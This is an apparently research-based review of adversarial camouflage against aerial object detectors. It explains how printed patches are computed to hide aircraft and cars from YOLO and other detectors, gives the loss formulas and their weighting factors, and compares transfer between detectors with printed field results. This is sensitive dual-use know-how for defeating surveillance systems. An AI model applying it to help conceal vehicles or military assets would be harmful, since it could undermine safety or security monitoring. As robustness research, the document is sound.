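# Adversarial camouflage against aerial detectors, and what it shows about robustness to adaptive adversaries

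## Overhead detectors and what an attacker can change

Adversarial camouflage is any physical change to an object or its surroundings that makes an automatic aerial detector miss the object or report one that is not there. The change may be a printed patch, a coat of paint, a heat pattern or a decoy. It combines the old military practice of hiding things from aircraft with a weakness in machine learning. Someone who studies a trained model can often construct an input that the model gets wrong and a human gets right. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces demonstrations of this to 2004 for spam filters and 2013 for deep neural networks.

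The weakness matters in aerial surveillance because analysts cannot look at all the imagery. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) explains that drones collect more footage than people can comfortably inspect, so a detector goes through it first and a human operator confirms or rejects what it flags. The researchers, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, estimate that this can cut the manual work by several orders of magnitude. But the operator never looks at a vehicle that the detector missed, so fooling the detector can be enough to hide a vehicle, even one that would be obvious to anyone who opened the image.

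### From an image to a list of boxes

A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class ("truck", "plane") and a score. Current detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The many constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are set by training on images in which people have already drawn the boxes. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a study of patterns that hide people from detectors, describes the steps inside a detector. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid and evaluates several candidate boxes of different shapes and sizes at every grid point. For each candidate it computes an objectness score, its confidence from 0 to 1 that the box contains an object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN pass the high-scoring candidates to a second network, which assigns the class. One-stage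 detectors such as the YOLO family do everything in a single pass. Transformer-based detectors, a more recent design, output the whole set of objects at once.

Many candidate boxes overlap the same truck, so most detectors end with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its overlapping neighbours. This makes an attack harder, because if a pattern suppresses one candidate, the detector keeps another. The truck disappears only when the scores of all the candidates that cover it fall together. Wu and colleagues put the number of such candidates in the hundreds or thousands.

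*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current member of the YOLO family. Its dense output holds 8,400 candidates per image. Its default output is a table of at most 300 rows with six numbers in each: four for the position of the box, one for the score and one for the class. Training rewards a single match per object, so the default output doesn't need a separate step for removing duplicate boxes. YOLO26 has no separate objectness score either and uses the class score instead.

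Before the operator sees the results, the software discards every row of this table that scores below a threshold somebody has set. In one satellite image from the TNO study, parked jets each carried a small square of random colours. The detector scored most of the jets between 0.45 and 0.78, but it scored one at 0.23. With the threshold at 0.4, the software dropped that jet from the results even though the table contained a box for it.

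Raising the score threshold removes false detections but can also remove correct ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image contains five trucks and the detector returns eight boxes. Five boxes are on trucks, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. The other three are on sheds and shadows, with scores of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Trucks found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
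|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A box normally counts as right if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a confidence threshold. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* that AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold varies across its range. For the five trucks that area is 0.81, which many papers would write as 81. A higher AP is better for the defender. For detectors that handle several classes, researchers report the mean of the APs, called mAP.

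AP can miss the effect of camouflage because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a pattern on the third truck lowers its score from 0.60 to 0.48, the order of the eight boxes does not change and AP stays at 0.81, yet at a threshold of 0.50 the truck no longer appears on the operator's screen. If the pattern instead removes every box on that truck at any score, AP falls to 0.63. The alternative measure, success rate, is the share of attempts in which the object went unreported at one fixed threshold. It is easier to understand, but it depends on a threshold that the experimenter picked, and a defender might pick another. Because each measure has a weakness, Wu and colleagues report both, and a reader who finds only one should ask about the other.

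### The view from above

Most detectors were developed on photographs taken at ground level, where cars appear upright. In *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021) present DOTA, a large public collection of overhead images. They regard rotation as the main difference between overhead and ground-level images. A truck seen from above can point in any direction. Upright boxes fit badly around a slanted truck and overlap in a full car park, so detectors for aerial work often draw rotated boxes. Overhead scenes are also more crowded, with an average of 159 labelled objects per image in the second version of DOTA, against about 7 in COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs.

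Objects in aerial images are also small. In COCO, an object counts as small below 32 by 32 pixels, and in DOTA the small class runs from 10 to 50 pixels, according to *Boundary and Position Information Mining for Aerial Small Object Detection* (2026). Object size varies greatly with flying height, even within one dataset. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that people in the drone dataset VisDrone occupy from 0.00014% of the frame, about three pixels, to 5.59%, roughly 40,000 times the area. An object of a few pixels carries little information about its appearance and, as *TOGBench* (2026) observes, is easily lost against the background. Jocher and colleagues point out that an object smaller than the finest grid step can also fall between the grid points during training, in which case the network learns nothing from it. YOLO26 contains a correction for this.

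The small size of objects in overhead images makes detectors less confident, but it also limits the patterns an attacker can use. At half a metre per pixel, a good resolution for satellite imagery, a car is about nine pixels long and a printed sheet one metre square covers four pixels, so any fine pattern on the sheet blurs into a few flat tones. A drone at low altitude would record the same sheet in detail. Whether a pattern works therefore depends on the camera and its altitude, which the attacker may not know.

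Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, note that overhead cameras look through long stretches of atmosphere, so haze, fog and shifting light degrade the picture. These conditions degrade both the object and the attacker's pattern.

Finally, the images can be huge. Some in DOTA measure 20,000 by 20,000 pixels, too large for a graphics processor to handle whole, so researchers commonly cut them into tiles. The TNO group used tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 400 for an image of that size. A detector that raises one false alarm in every ten tiles would raise forty per image. Lowering the detection threshold to find a camouflaged truck would add more false alarms, so a defender cannot rely on that alone.

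### A net and a computed pattern

A camouflage net removes information by covering a vehicle's outline and shadows, and it can work against both human observers and software. Adhikari and colleagues note that large objects such as planes and buildings are hard to cover quickly, and that the covered shape may still be recognisable.

An adversarial patch is a bounded printed pattern with pixels computed to make a detector err. It leaves most of the object in plain view. The detector calculates its score from pixel values, so anyone who has the weights can work out whether a slightly different colour at each pixel of the patch would raise or lower the score. They can then change all the pixels a little in the direction that serves the attack, and repeat. A person looking at a patched plane sees a garish smear on top of it but still recognises the plane.

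Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) formally define adversarial examples for classifiers in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*. Given a model *f*₁, a human judge *f*₂, an original image *x* and an altered image *x*\*, they call *x*\* an adversarial example if *f*₁(*x*\*) ≠ *f*₁(*x*), *f*₂(*x*\*) = *f*₂(*x*), and the two images remain close in the features that the human uses. Patches fit the last condition poorly because anyone can see them. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defenses, uses a looser condition that allows a patch to contain anything, provided it is small enough for a human to recognise the object.

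Wu and colleagues separated the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the body. They pasted rectangles onto people in photographs and measured how well the detector YOLOv2 still found them. Without a rectangle, the detector's average precision (AP) was 63.6 out of 100. A plain grey rectangle lowered it to 48.0 by covering part of the body. A crop from a Seurat painting, chosen because it looked like the computed patch, lowered it to 43.4, and the computed patch itself lowered it to 10.7. Most of the drop came from the exact arrangement of pixels, since the similar-looking crop did little more than the grey rectangle. Studies of patches need a control like the grey rectangle, because without it a reader would credit the pattern with the whole fall from 63.6.

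It is not settled why networks have this weakness. NIST suggests that they may rely on "non-robust features", regularities in the training images that help predict the label but mean nothing to human viewers. A network may have learned to associate some textures with planes and others with empty tarmac, and a patch can contain a high concentration of the second kind. Training constrains the outputs only on images like those in the training set, and computed patterns are out of distribution, meaning unlike those images.

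Ordinary testing rarely reveals such failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Bad weather is like one of these random trials, but an attacker searches for the input that causes the failure. A detector that works well in fog and at dusk may therefore still fail when an attacker uses a sheet of printed vinyl.

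### The attacker's goal, knowledge and reach

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defense, because a claim of robustness made without specifying an attacker is either impossible to refute or refuted by any experiment, so it cannot be tested.

Most work on attacking detectors pursues one of two goals. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls them the hiding attack, which makes the detector miss a real object, and the appearing attack, which makes it report an object that is not there. Other papers call these disappearance and creation attacks. A hiding attack pushes an object's score below the detection threshold, which lowers recall, while an appearing attack raises a false detection's score above the threshold, which lowers precision. Lowering the threshold to recover hidden trucks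 therefore also lets in weaker false detections. These can do harm even if none is convincing on its own. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists flooding operators with false detections among the attacker's possible aims.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they can't see inside the model but may be able to submit images and see the output. Enemy drone software is normally a black box that the attacker can't query, so they have to use a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and used on another. Transfer attacks work better than one might expect, but unevenly. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a patch computed on YOLOv2 cut the AP of a Faster R-CNN model from 82.2 to 21.5, while a plain grey rectangle cut it to 50.0. A patch computed on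 another Faster R-CNN model cut YOLOv3's AP only from 81.6 to 57.6, not far below the 65.6 with a grey rectangle. Biggio and Roli (2017) remark in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that a black-box attacker at least knows what the system is for, and hence roughly what data it was trained on. Attackers may know more about aerial detectors, because the YOLO models are public and widely used.

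An attack can be digital or physical. A digital attack edits the image file, whereas a physical attack changes the scene before the camera sees it. Someone hiding a truck from a hostile drone has no access to the file, so for camouflage only physical attacks are a real threat, and digital results are simulations of them. A physical attacker can use a flat patch, a texture over the whole surface, or projected light. Attacks designed on a computer lose much of their effect in the field. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to printers that cannot reproduce the computed colours, and to shadow, changing light, partial covering and bent surfaces.

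The pattern also doesn't have to be on the object. *DetectorGuard* treats patches over, close to and far from the object as separate threat models, and earlier attacks had succeeded from all three positions. One reason patches away from the object can work is that detectors learn backgrounds along with objects, as Zhao and colleagues noticed.

Woo and Lee provide a complete threat model for the aerial case. Their attacker wants to lower the objectness score of a parked vehicle, knows the detector completely, and can print patterns and lay them on or around the vehicle. They deliberately make the generous assumption of complete knowledge to measure the worst case, so their results are weaker evidence about an attacker who has to guess the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes the general point that attack success rates from different threat models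 should not be ranked together. Results for a detector alone should likewise not be equated with results for the system around it. According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, a pattern that hides a person in one frame may achieve little if tracking software picks the person up again in the next or a thermal camera is also in use.

The last distinction is whether the attacker knows the defense. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues hold that defenders should assume attackers have it. They follow a principle that cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which is to assume the method will leak and rely only on small, replaceable secrets such as keys. They consider tests against attackers unaware of the defense to be of very limited use. Most published defenses in their own survey had been broken quickly once someone seriously attacked them, which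 supports their view.

### Moves and counter-moves

An arms race, in the strict sense, is a sequence in which each side sees the other's last move before choosing its own. The standard example is spam, where each move followed a study of the other side's working system. Biggio and Roli describe how filters learned to recognise the words of spam, so spammers misspelled them and padded their messages with innocent ones. From 2005 spammers put the text inside images. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

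Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive because each side learns only from what has already happened to it. They recommend that designers play the attacker themselves for several rounds before releasing a system. How well this protects the system depends on how well the designers anticipate attacks that have not happened yet.

The TNO group writes that detection and camouflage are in "continuous competition", but published research often leaves out one side's response to the other. When a laboratory tests a new defense on patches that other people computed years earlier, no attacker has had a chance to adapt to that defense, although the defender already knew about the attack.

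## A printed patch that hides parked aircraft in satellite images

In 2020, Adhikari and colleagues at TNO set out to hide aircraft from aerial detectors with computed patterns. They knew of no earlier attempt to hide objects this way, and adapted a method that Thys and colleagues had published the year before for hiding people from surveillance cameras. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) traces the other physical attacks on aerial detectors up to that time to the same method, so the TNO study is a good example of how such patches are made.

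### Computing the patch

The TNO group computed a patch by freezing the detector's weights and changing only the patch's pixels. They started from a square of random colours. In each round, their program pasted the current square onto every labelled aircraft in a batch of images, ran the detector, and adjusted every pixel slightly to lower the detector's scores. After 200 passes through the training images, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card, they had a single pattern for all types of aircraft.

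Before pasting the square onto an aircraft, the program scaled it to fit, rotated it by a random angle, added noise and altered the contrast. Planes on an airfield point in every direction, so a pattern that works at only one angle is of little use. Because of the rotation, the finished patches consist mostly of rings, which look the same at any angle.

This technique is called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the patch with the lowest average loss over many images and many random changes:

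*p*\* = arg min E[ *L*( *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*) ) ]

Here *p* is the patch, *x* is a random training image and *t* is a random mix of rotation, scaling and noise. *A* pastes the transformed patch into the image, and the loss *L* is low when the attack succeeds. E is the average over *x* and *t*, and "arg min" picks the patch with the lowest average loss. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, measured the benefit of random transformations on a few photographs of aircraft. Their patch cut the detector's mAP to 12.8 with the transformations, but only to 43.5 without them.

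Simulating more kinds of change doesn't always help. Woo and Lee added rain, fog, snow and other weather to the training images for a patch on a car roof. In digital tests, this patch lowered objectness scores by 54%, compared with 73% for a patch trained without weather. They conclude that adding weather was unnecessary. But the detector's mAP was 4.1 with the weather-trained patch and 6.0 with the other, so by that measure the weather-trained patch was the slightly better attack.

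### What the loss rewards

The loss has three terms:

*L* = max *S* + α · NPS(*p*) + β · TV(*p*)

The first term is the highest objectness score the detector gives anything in the image. The program always lowers the score of whichever box is currently highest, so it gradually lowers the scores of all the candidate boxes that cover an aircraft. Lian and colleagues replaced the maximum with the mean score of all detected objects, so that each round acts on every aircraft still visible. They credit this change for most of their improvement over the method of Thys and colleagues, but the improvement was modest on YOLOv2, where AP fell to 6.3, compared with 9.6 for the earlier method. They left class scores out of the loss because lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for some other class.

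NPS, the non-printability score, is there because a screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each pixel *pᵢⱼ* it takes the distance to the nearest colour *c* in a list *C* of printable colours, and adds up the distances:

NPS(*p*) = Σ min |*pᵢⱼ* − *c*|, with the minimum taken over *c* in *C*

The list of printable colours is usually generic. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and limited their patch to the colours their printer had produced. Compared with a generic set of colours, the measured set made the attack stronger against some models and weaker against others.

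TV, the total variation, adds up the jumps in colour between neighbouring pixels:

TV(*p*) = Σ √( (*pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ* − *pᵢⱼ*)² + (*pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁* − *pᵢⱼ*)² )

A flat area adds nothing to this sum and speckle adds a lot. Without the term, the program could produce fine noise that no camera would record from the air. Smoothness weakens the attack less than one might expect. Lian and colleagues found that for most detectors, patches of 50 by 50 pixels worked about as well as those of 150 by 150.

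The factors α and β set how much weight printability and smoothness get relative to hiding the object. Lian and colleagues used α = 0.01 and β = 2.5, and Woo and Lee kept these values in 2026.

### Five layouts and a noise control

The TNO group computed the patches on 2,200 DOTA tiles with aircraft and tested them on another 850, in both cases against a copy of YOLOv2 already trained on DOTA. They compared five layouts: a large patch on the aircraft, a small one, a large one beside the aircraft, a small one in duller colours, and two even smaller ones together. The large patch was a fifth as wide as the aircraft's box and the small one a tenth. On an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan, they would be roughly 7 and 3.6 metres across.

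For each layout, the group also tested a patch of random noise with the same size and position.

| Layout | AP with noise | AP with computed patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 | 46.7 |
| Small patch on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 | 56.2 |
| Large patch beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 | 15.7 |

The noise patch, like the grey rectangle that Wu and colleagues used, measures the effect of covering alone. The large adversarial patch lowered AP from 100 to 5.6, and noise accounts for about half of that fall. The small noise patch lowered AP by only six points, so nearly all of the small adversarial patch's effect comes from its pattern.

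Which pattern is more powerful depends on the measure. The group concludes from the differences that the small one is, but the large one removed a greater share of the points it had left to remove, 89% of 52.3, compared with 60% for the small one. With the detection threshold set so that four out of five reported boxes were correct, the large pattern hid every aircraft in the test.

In the image of parked jets described earlier, replacing the random squares with computed patches lowered the jets' scores to between 0.01 and 0.04, except for one jet at 0.14. Those scores are too low for a defender to recover the jets by lowering the threshold.

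The other layouts lowered the detector's AP less. A patch beside the aircraft would be the easiest to use, since nobody has to climb onto the aircraft to place it, but the detector kept most of its AP. Two small patches worked no better than one. The patch's size during training also mattered. When the group shrank the large patch to the size of the small one, the shrunken patch lowered AP by 23.6 points compared with noise, less than half the drop caused by the patch trained at that size.

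Random noise differs from a computed patch in both its colours and their arrangement, so a stricter control shuffles the patch's own pixels. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 follow-up at TNO by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, used this control to test a faint pattern laid over the whole image file. The pattern cut mAP from 0.55 to 0.07. The same pixels in random order cut it only to 0.46, and plain noise left it at 0.55, so most of the effect came from the arrangement.

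### Limits of the TNO result

The group pasted its patches into image files and did not print any. It expected printed versions to work about as well, since printed patches had already hidden people from cameras. Later groups tested this with printed sheets on car roofs. Wise and Plested raise the more basic objection that nobody could fix the patch in the published example in place, because it covers much of the aircraft and extends past its edges.

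This was also a white-box attack, because the group computed and tested the patches on the same copy of YOLOv2.

The group scored the detector against its own output on the clean images, not against labels drawn by people. Every box that scored at least 0.4 on a clean image counted as a real aircraft, which is why AP without a patch is 100. Any aircraft the detector missed on the clean images was left out of the test, and anything it mistook for an aircraft counted as one. The comparison between noise and computed patches is still fair, because both are scored against the same boxes. But the figures measure changes in one detector's output, so an AP of 37.8 here does not mean the same as it would in a study with human labels.

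### Ten detectors instead of one

Lian and colleagues tested whether patches computed on one detector also work on others. They call their method AP-PA, for "adaptive-patch-based physical attack". "Adaptive" means that the program resizes the patch to keep a fixed proportion to each aircraft, not that the attacker adapts to a defense. The study includes no defense. The researchers trained ten detectors on DOTA, computed a patch on each, and tried every patch on every detector, again counting the output on clean images as 100. The table gives part of their results for patches on the aircraft.

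| Patch computed on | AP of YOLOv2 | AP of YOLOv5x | AP of Faster R-CNN | AP of Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6.3 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 86.0 |
| YOLOv5x | 8.7 | 73.9 | 55.3 | 83.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 14.3 | 84.8 | 32.9 | 80.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 66.1 | 85.8 | 29.6 | 73.6 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 96.6 | 81.4 | 89.1 |

The detector under attack mattered more than the model used to compute the patch. YOLOv2 failed against patches computed on almost any model. YOLOv5x, the largest of the YOLOv5 models, kept an AP of 73.9 even against a patch computed on its own weights, and the transformer-based detector did about as well. The abstract reports AP drops of up to 87.86 points when the attacker knows the model and 85.48 when the attacker does not. Both figures are for YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model in the test.

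The table also shows that patches transfer better in some directions than in others. A patch computed on YOLOv5x nearly stopped YOLOv2 from detecting aircraft, but a patch computed on YOLOv2 affected YOLOv5x little more than noise did. The patch computed on the transformer degraded Faster R-CNN's detection slightly more than the patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use would therefore do better to compute the patch on a recent one, although the gain against other recent models may be small.

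Placing patches beside the aircraft looked more effective here than in the TNO study. A patch on the aircraft still worked better against YOLOv2, but a patch beside it lowered AP to 62.7 against YOLOv5x and to 57.9 against the transformer. Lian and colleagues ran no noise control for the patches beside the aircraft, reasoning that these patches don't cover anything. The TNO results support that choice for YOLOv2, since noise beside an aircraft lowered AP by one point, but clutter next to an object might affect a newer detector differently. The physical tests by Lian and colleagues used model aircraft.

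### Patches for drone views

Drones change height and angle, whereas satellites look straight down from a fixed distance. In *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023), Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas computed patches for cars, trucks, buses and people in the drone dataset VisDrone. They replaced the printability score with random colour shifts during training, treating the printer as one more source of variation. On a small YOLOv5 model, mAP was 0.66 without patches, 0.40 with random noise and 0.11 with computed patches. A patch computed on the small model for cars also worked on the large one, hiding 69% to 79% of the cars that the detector had found without it. But both models belong to the same family, so this transfer is much easier than from YOLOv2 to a transformer.

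These patches were far larger relative to the object than those at TNO. They took up 30% of the object's box, and when the group reduced that to 20%, the success rate fell from 78% to 41%. The group also excluded objects that filled less than 0.05% of the image, which are common in drone footage, because they had too little room for a patch.

### Colours that people overlook

A bright patch on a grey aircraft may fool the detector but still be noticed by anyone who opens the image, or by software that looks for patches. For their fourth layout, the TNO group added a term to the loss that penalised colourfulness, using a formula based on people's ratings of photographs. The duller patch lowered AP much less than the ordinary small patch. The group infers that much of a patch's effect on the detector comes from its colour. A simpler explanation could be that every added constraint rules out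 some patterns, and the most effective ones may be among them.

Wise and Plested alternated steps that made the patch more deceptive with steps that brought its colours closer to the aircraft beneath, and varied how often the deceptive steps occurred. When every round included a deceptive step, the detector's mAP fell to 10.9. With one every second round it fell to 36.4, and with one every fourth round to 67.6, while the visible difference shrank to a third. The least visible patch was about as effective as a plain white square, which gave 68.6. Their best patch lowered mAP to 6.7 with about two-thirds of the visible difference of a standard one. They used only five photographs and computed a separate patch for each, which is much easier than finding one pattern for all aircraft.

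In *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, Kong, Liang and Ren (2024) tried to avoid the trade-off by fixing the main colours in advance and leaving the texture free. They used an image generator with prompts such as "desert, sand, camouflage" and searched for versions of its output that fooled the detector. On a scale where mAP on clean images is 100, their sand-coloured patch reduced a YOLOv5 model's mAP to 5.5, close to the 4.9 achieved by the garish patch from Thys and colleagues. Tinting the garish patch to match the sand made it less effective, with an mAP of 9.9.

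But random noise in the same place left 11.4. Covering 30% of the vehicle accounted for almost all of the drop, and the patches differed by only a few points. Against a YOLOv5 model trained on drone images, the sand-coloured patch left 21.4 and noise left 26.3. The study therefore shows that a patch matching the surroundings works almost as well as a bright one, but the bright patch had added little to the effect of covering the vehicle.

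*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) provides better evidence that muted patterns can work. Its camouflage for people used only fixed palettes, and it lowered AP by about 0.37 on average across several YOLO models, compared with non-adversarial patterns in the same colours. Together, these results suggest that toning down a finished patch weakens the attack more than limiting its colours from the start. It is less certain how well such patterns escape human notice. Kong and colleagues measured colour difference and used a neural network to approximate human attention, while Wise and Plested used a formula for perceived colour difference.

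### Old patches on new detectors

The TNO study used YOLOv2, a detector that is long out of date. Quaranta's master's thesis, *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (2025), took the five TNO patches from the published paper and tested them on YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLOv10, along with five patches from other studies. The three most effective of the ten came from TNO, but they had little effect. The best lowered mAP by 0.23 on one YOLOv5 model and by 0.03 on a YOLOv10 model trained on real images. A second YOLOv10 model, whose training data included synthetic images, lost 0.10.

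Quaranta noticed that the best patches all had rings around a central dot and drew a patch of three such "eyes" by hand. It lowered mAP by 0.19 on the YOLOv5 model that the computed patches had affected most, about as much as those patches did. So whatever effect the computed patches still had on a new detector depended little on the exact pixels that TNO's program had found. The test is an imperfect guide to parked aircraft, because the targets were flying drones and the patches were enlarged copies of printed figures.

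*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) supports the same conclusion for everyday photographs. Patches computed for other models lowered the mAP of YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11 by only three to four points each.

However, Quaranta also computed new patterns on the three YOLO versions and lowered detection on all of them, especially with a pattern repeated over the whole surface. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports that new patches still degraded YOLOv10's performance after the detector was retrained on earlier ones. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), which attacks detectors on paired visible and infrared drone images, a patch computed on YOLOv8 succeeded 91% of the time on one other detector and 59% on another. A defender who tests a current detector only with patches from 2020 will therefore overestimate its robustness.

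The 2026 decal study by Shrestha and colleagues is the main reason for caution about the new successes. After they subtracted the effect of a control patch of the same size, the attack raised no detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points. Their printed decals had no measurable effect. They designed the attack with full knowledge of only one of the four detectors, which partly explains its weakness. But the decals also had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle, use colours the printer could produce, and contain no detail finer than the camera could record from the air. Most of the digital studies leave out at least one of these conditions.

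## Printed patches on car roofs, and a 2026 defense tested on the same street

The TNO group expected its aircraft patches to work when printed but did not print them. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches for cars. They laid them on and around three cars, filmed the cars from above, and released the detector and the images. In 2026, another group used the same detector and the same street to test a defense.

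### A roof patch and three strips

Du and colleagues attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained on 20,306 overhead images of cars, and they assumed that the attacker knows the detector completely. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, at a height of 40 metres, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres. They computed separate patches for each site from 780 images of the street and 500 of the car park, using the same kind of loss function as the TNO group.

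They tried two layouts. The first was a single sheet on the car's roof, 119 by 84 centimetres. The second was three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around three sides of a parking position, and the driver pulled in between them. They tried the strips only on the street, because the cars in the car park stood too close together.

Nobody can film the same moment with and without a patch, so the group compared averages over many video frames. Its measure is the objectness score ratio (OSR):

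OSR = (car's mean objectness score with the patch) / (car's mean objectness score without it)

A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and a ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the car's score to a quarter.

| Place | Car | Layout | Conditions | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 |
| Street | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.251 |
| Street | Grey | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.255 |
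| Street | Grey | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.429 |
| Street | White | Roof | Moving, sun and shade | 0.286 |
| Street | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.285 |
| Street | White | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.197 |
| Street | White | Strips | Parked, sun | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.509 |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | Parked, shade | 0.208 |
| Car park | White | Roof | Parked, sun | 0.746 |

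Every printed patch lowered the score, by between 25% and 80%. The study's text gives 85% as the upper end, but its table doesn't support that figure. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the detector still reports the car. A car that scores 0.9 without a patch falls below a threshold of 0.5 only if the ratio is under about 0.56. By that standard, the roof patches on the street would hide their cars in a typical frame. The white car would stay visible with the strips, and in the car park with a patch on its roof, at about 0.67 in both cases.

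On the street, light made little difference to the results for the grey car and some difference for the white one. In the car park, the patch worked far better on the blue car than on the other two, but the blue car was the only one in the shade, so either its colour or the light could explain the result. The group says it could not film every combination because flights needed enough staff and approval from the aviation authority.

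### The gap between edited images and printed sheets

Before printing the patches, Du and colleagues pasted them into photographs and measured how far the scores fell. The next table shows the share of its score that a car kept in the edited photographs and with printed patches. The comparison is approximate because the printed results are for parked cars in the sun, while the edited-image results are averages over all the cars in the test photographs.

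| Place and layout | Edited images | Printed, grey car | Printed, white car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof patch | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Street, strips | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Car park, roof patch | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

The strips were more effective than the roof patch in edited images of the street, but clearly less effective once printed. Printing alone cannot explain the gap, because the roof patch on the street was no less effective printed than in edited images.

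Woo and Lee, who repeated the digital part of this work in 2026, suggest that the strips work by changing the surroundings that the detector associates with a car. A program can paste the strips at exactly the right distance and scale, but on a real street the camera angle shifts, the car parks slightly off centre, and something may cover part of a strip. A roof patch moves with the car, so it stays in position. The explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it, for example by moving the strips a little at a time. Du and colleagues had varied the rotation and size of the pasted patterns during training, which should have made the strips somewhat less sensitive to careless placement.

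A second explanation is that a digitally pasted patch keeps its own colours and sharpness whatever the scene looks like, whereas a printed one reflects the light that falls on it. *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* calls this mismatch "digital-to-physical visual inconsistency" and proposes adjusting the patch to the look of the background while computing it. That may well improve printed patches, but the mismatch affects both roof patches and strips, so it doesn't explain why the strips lost so much more.

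In the car park, the roof patch was also weaker in print than on screen, but the loss varied by car. On screen it lowered scores by 88% on average, and in print by 79% on the blue car, 49% on the grey one and 25% on the white one. The drone flew higher than the tenth-floor camera, so a sheet of the same size looked smaller, but the patches and surroundings also differed, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

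The field test also lacked a printed control, such as a sheet of random colours, to show how much of the fall in score came from merely covering the roof. In edited images of the street, random roof patches left cars with 71% of their score, while the printed computed patches left them with 20% to 34%, so the pattern almost certainly mattered there. In three other cases, the computed pattern did little or no better on paper than random colours did on screen. In the car park, random roof patches left cars with 49%, while the printed computed patches left the grey car with 51% and the white one with 75%. On the street, random strips left cars with 78%, and the printed computed strips left the white car with 75%.

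### Simulated weather

Du and colleagues trained some patches on images with artificial sun, snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves added, because they expected outdoor patches to need it. On the street, these patches lowered scores by 60%, compared with 71% for patches trained without weather. They were weaker even when the test images contained the same artificial weather, lowering scores by 56% compared with 62%. They were also weaker in the car park.

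Woo and Lee offer a possible reason. The program adds the weather after pasting the patch, so fog or rain blurs the pattern it is optimizing. Changes to the pattern that help in one kind of weather may also not help in another, so the changes partly cancel out. The resulting pattern works moderately well in many conditions but not especially well in any.

Their measurements leave some doubt about whether weather training failed. Their weather-trained roof patch was weaker by objectness scores but stronger by mAP. The two measures gave the same opposite results in all six of their comparisons, which covered three layouts with and without weather in the test images. A patch that lowers objectness scores less on average can still lower mAP more if it pushes more cars' scores below those of false detections. However, Du and colleagues found that weather training produced weaker patches by average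 precision too.

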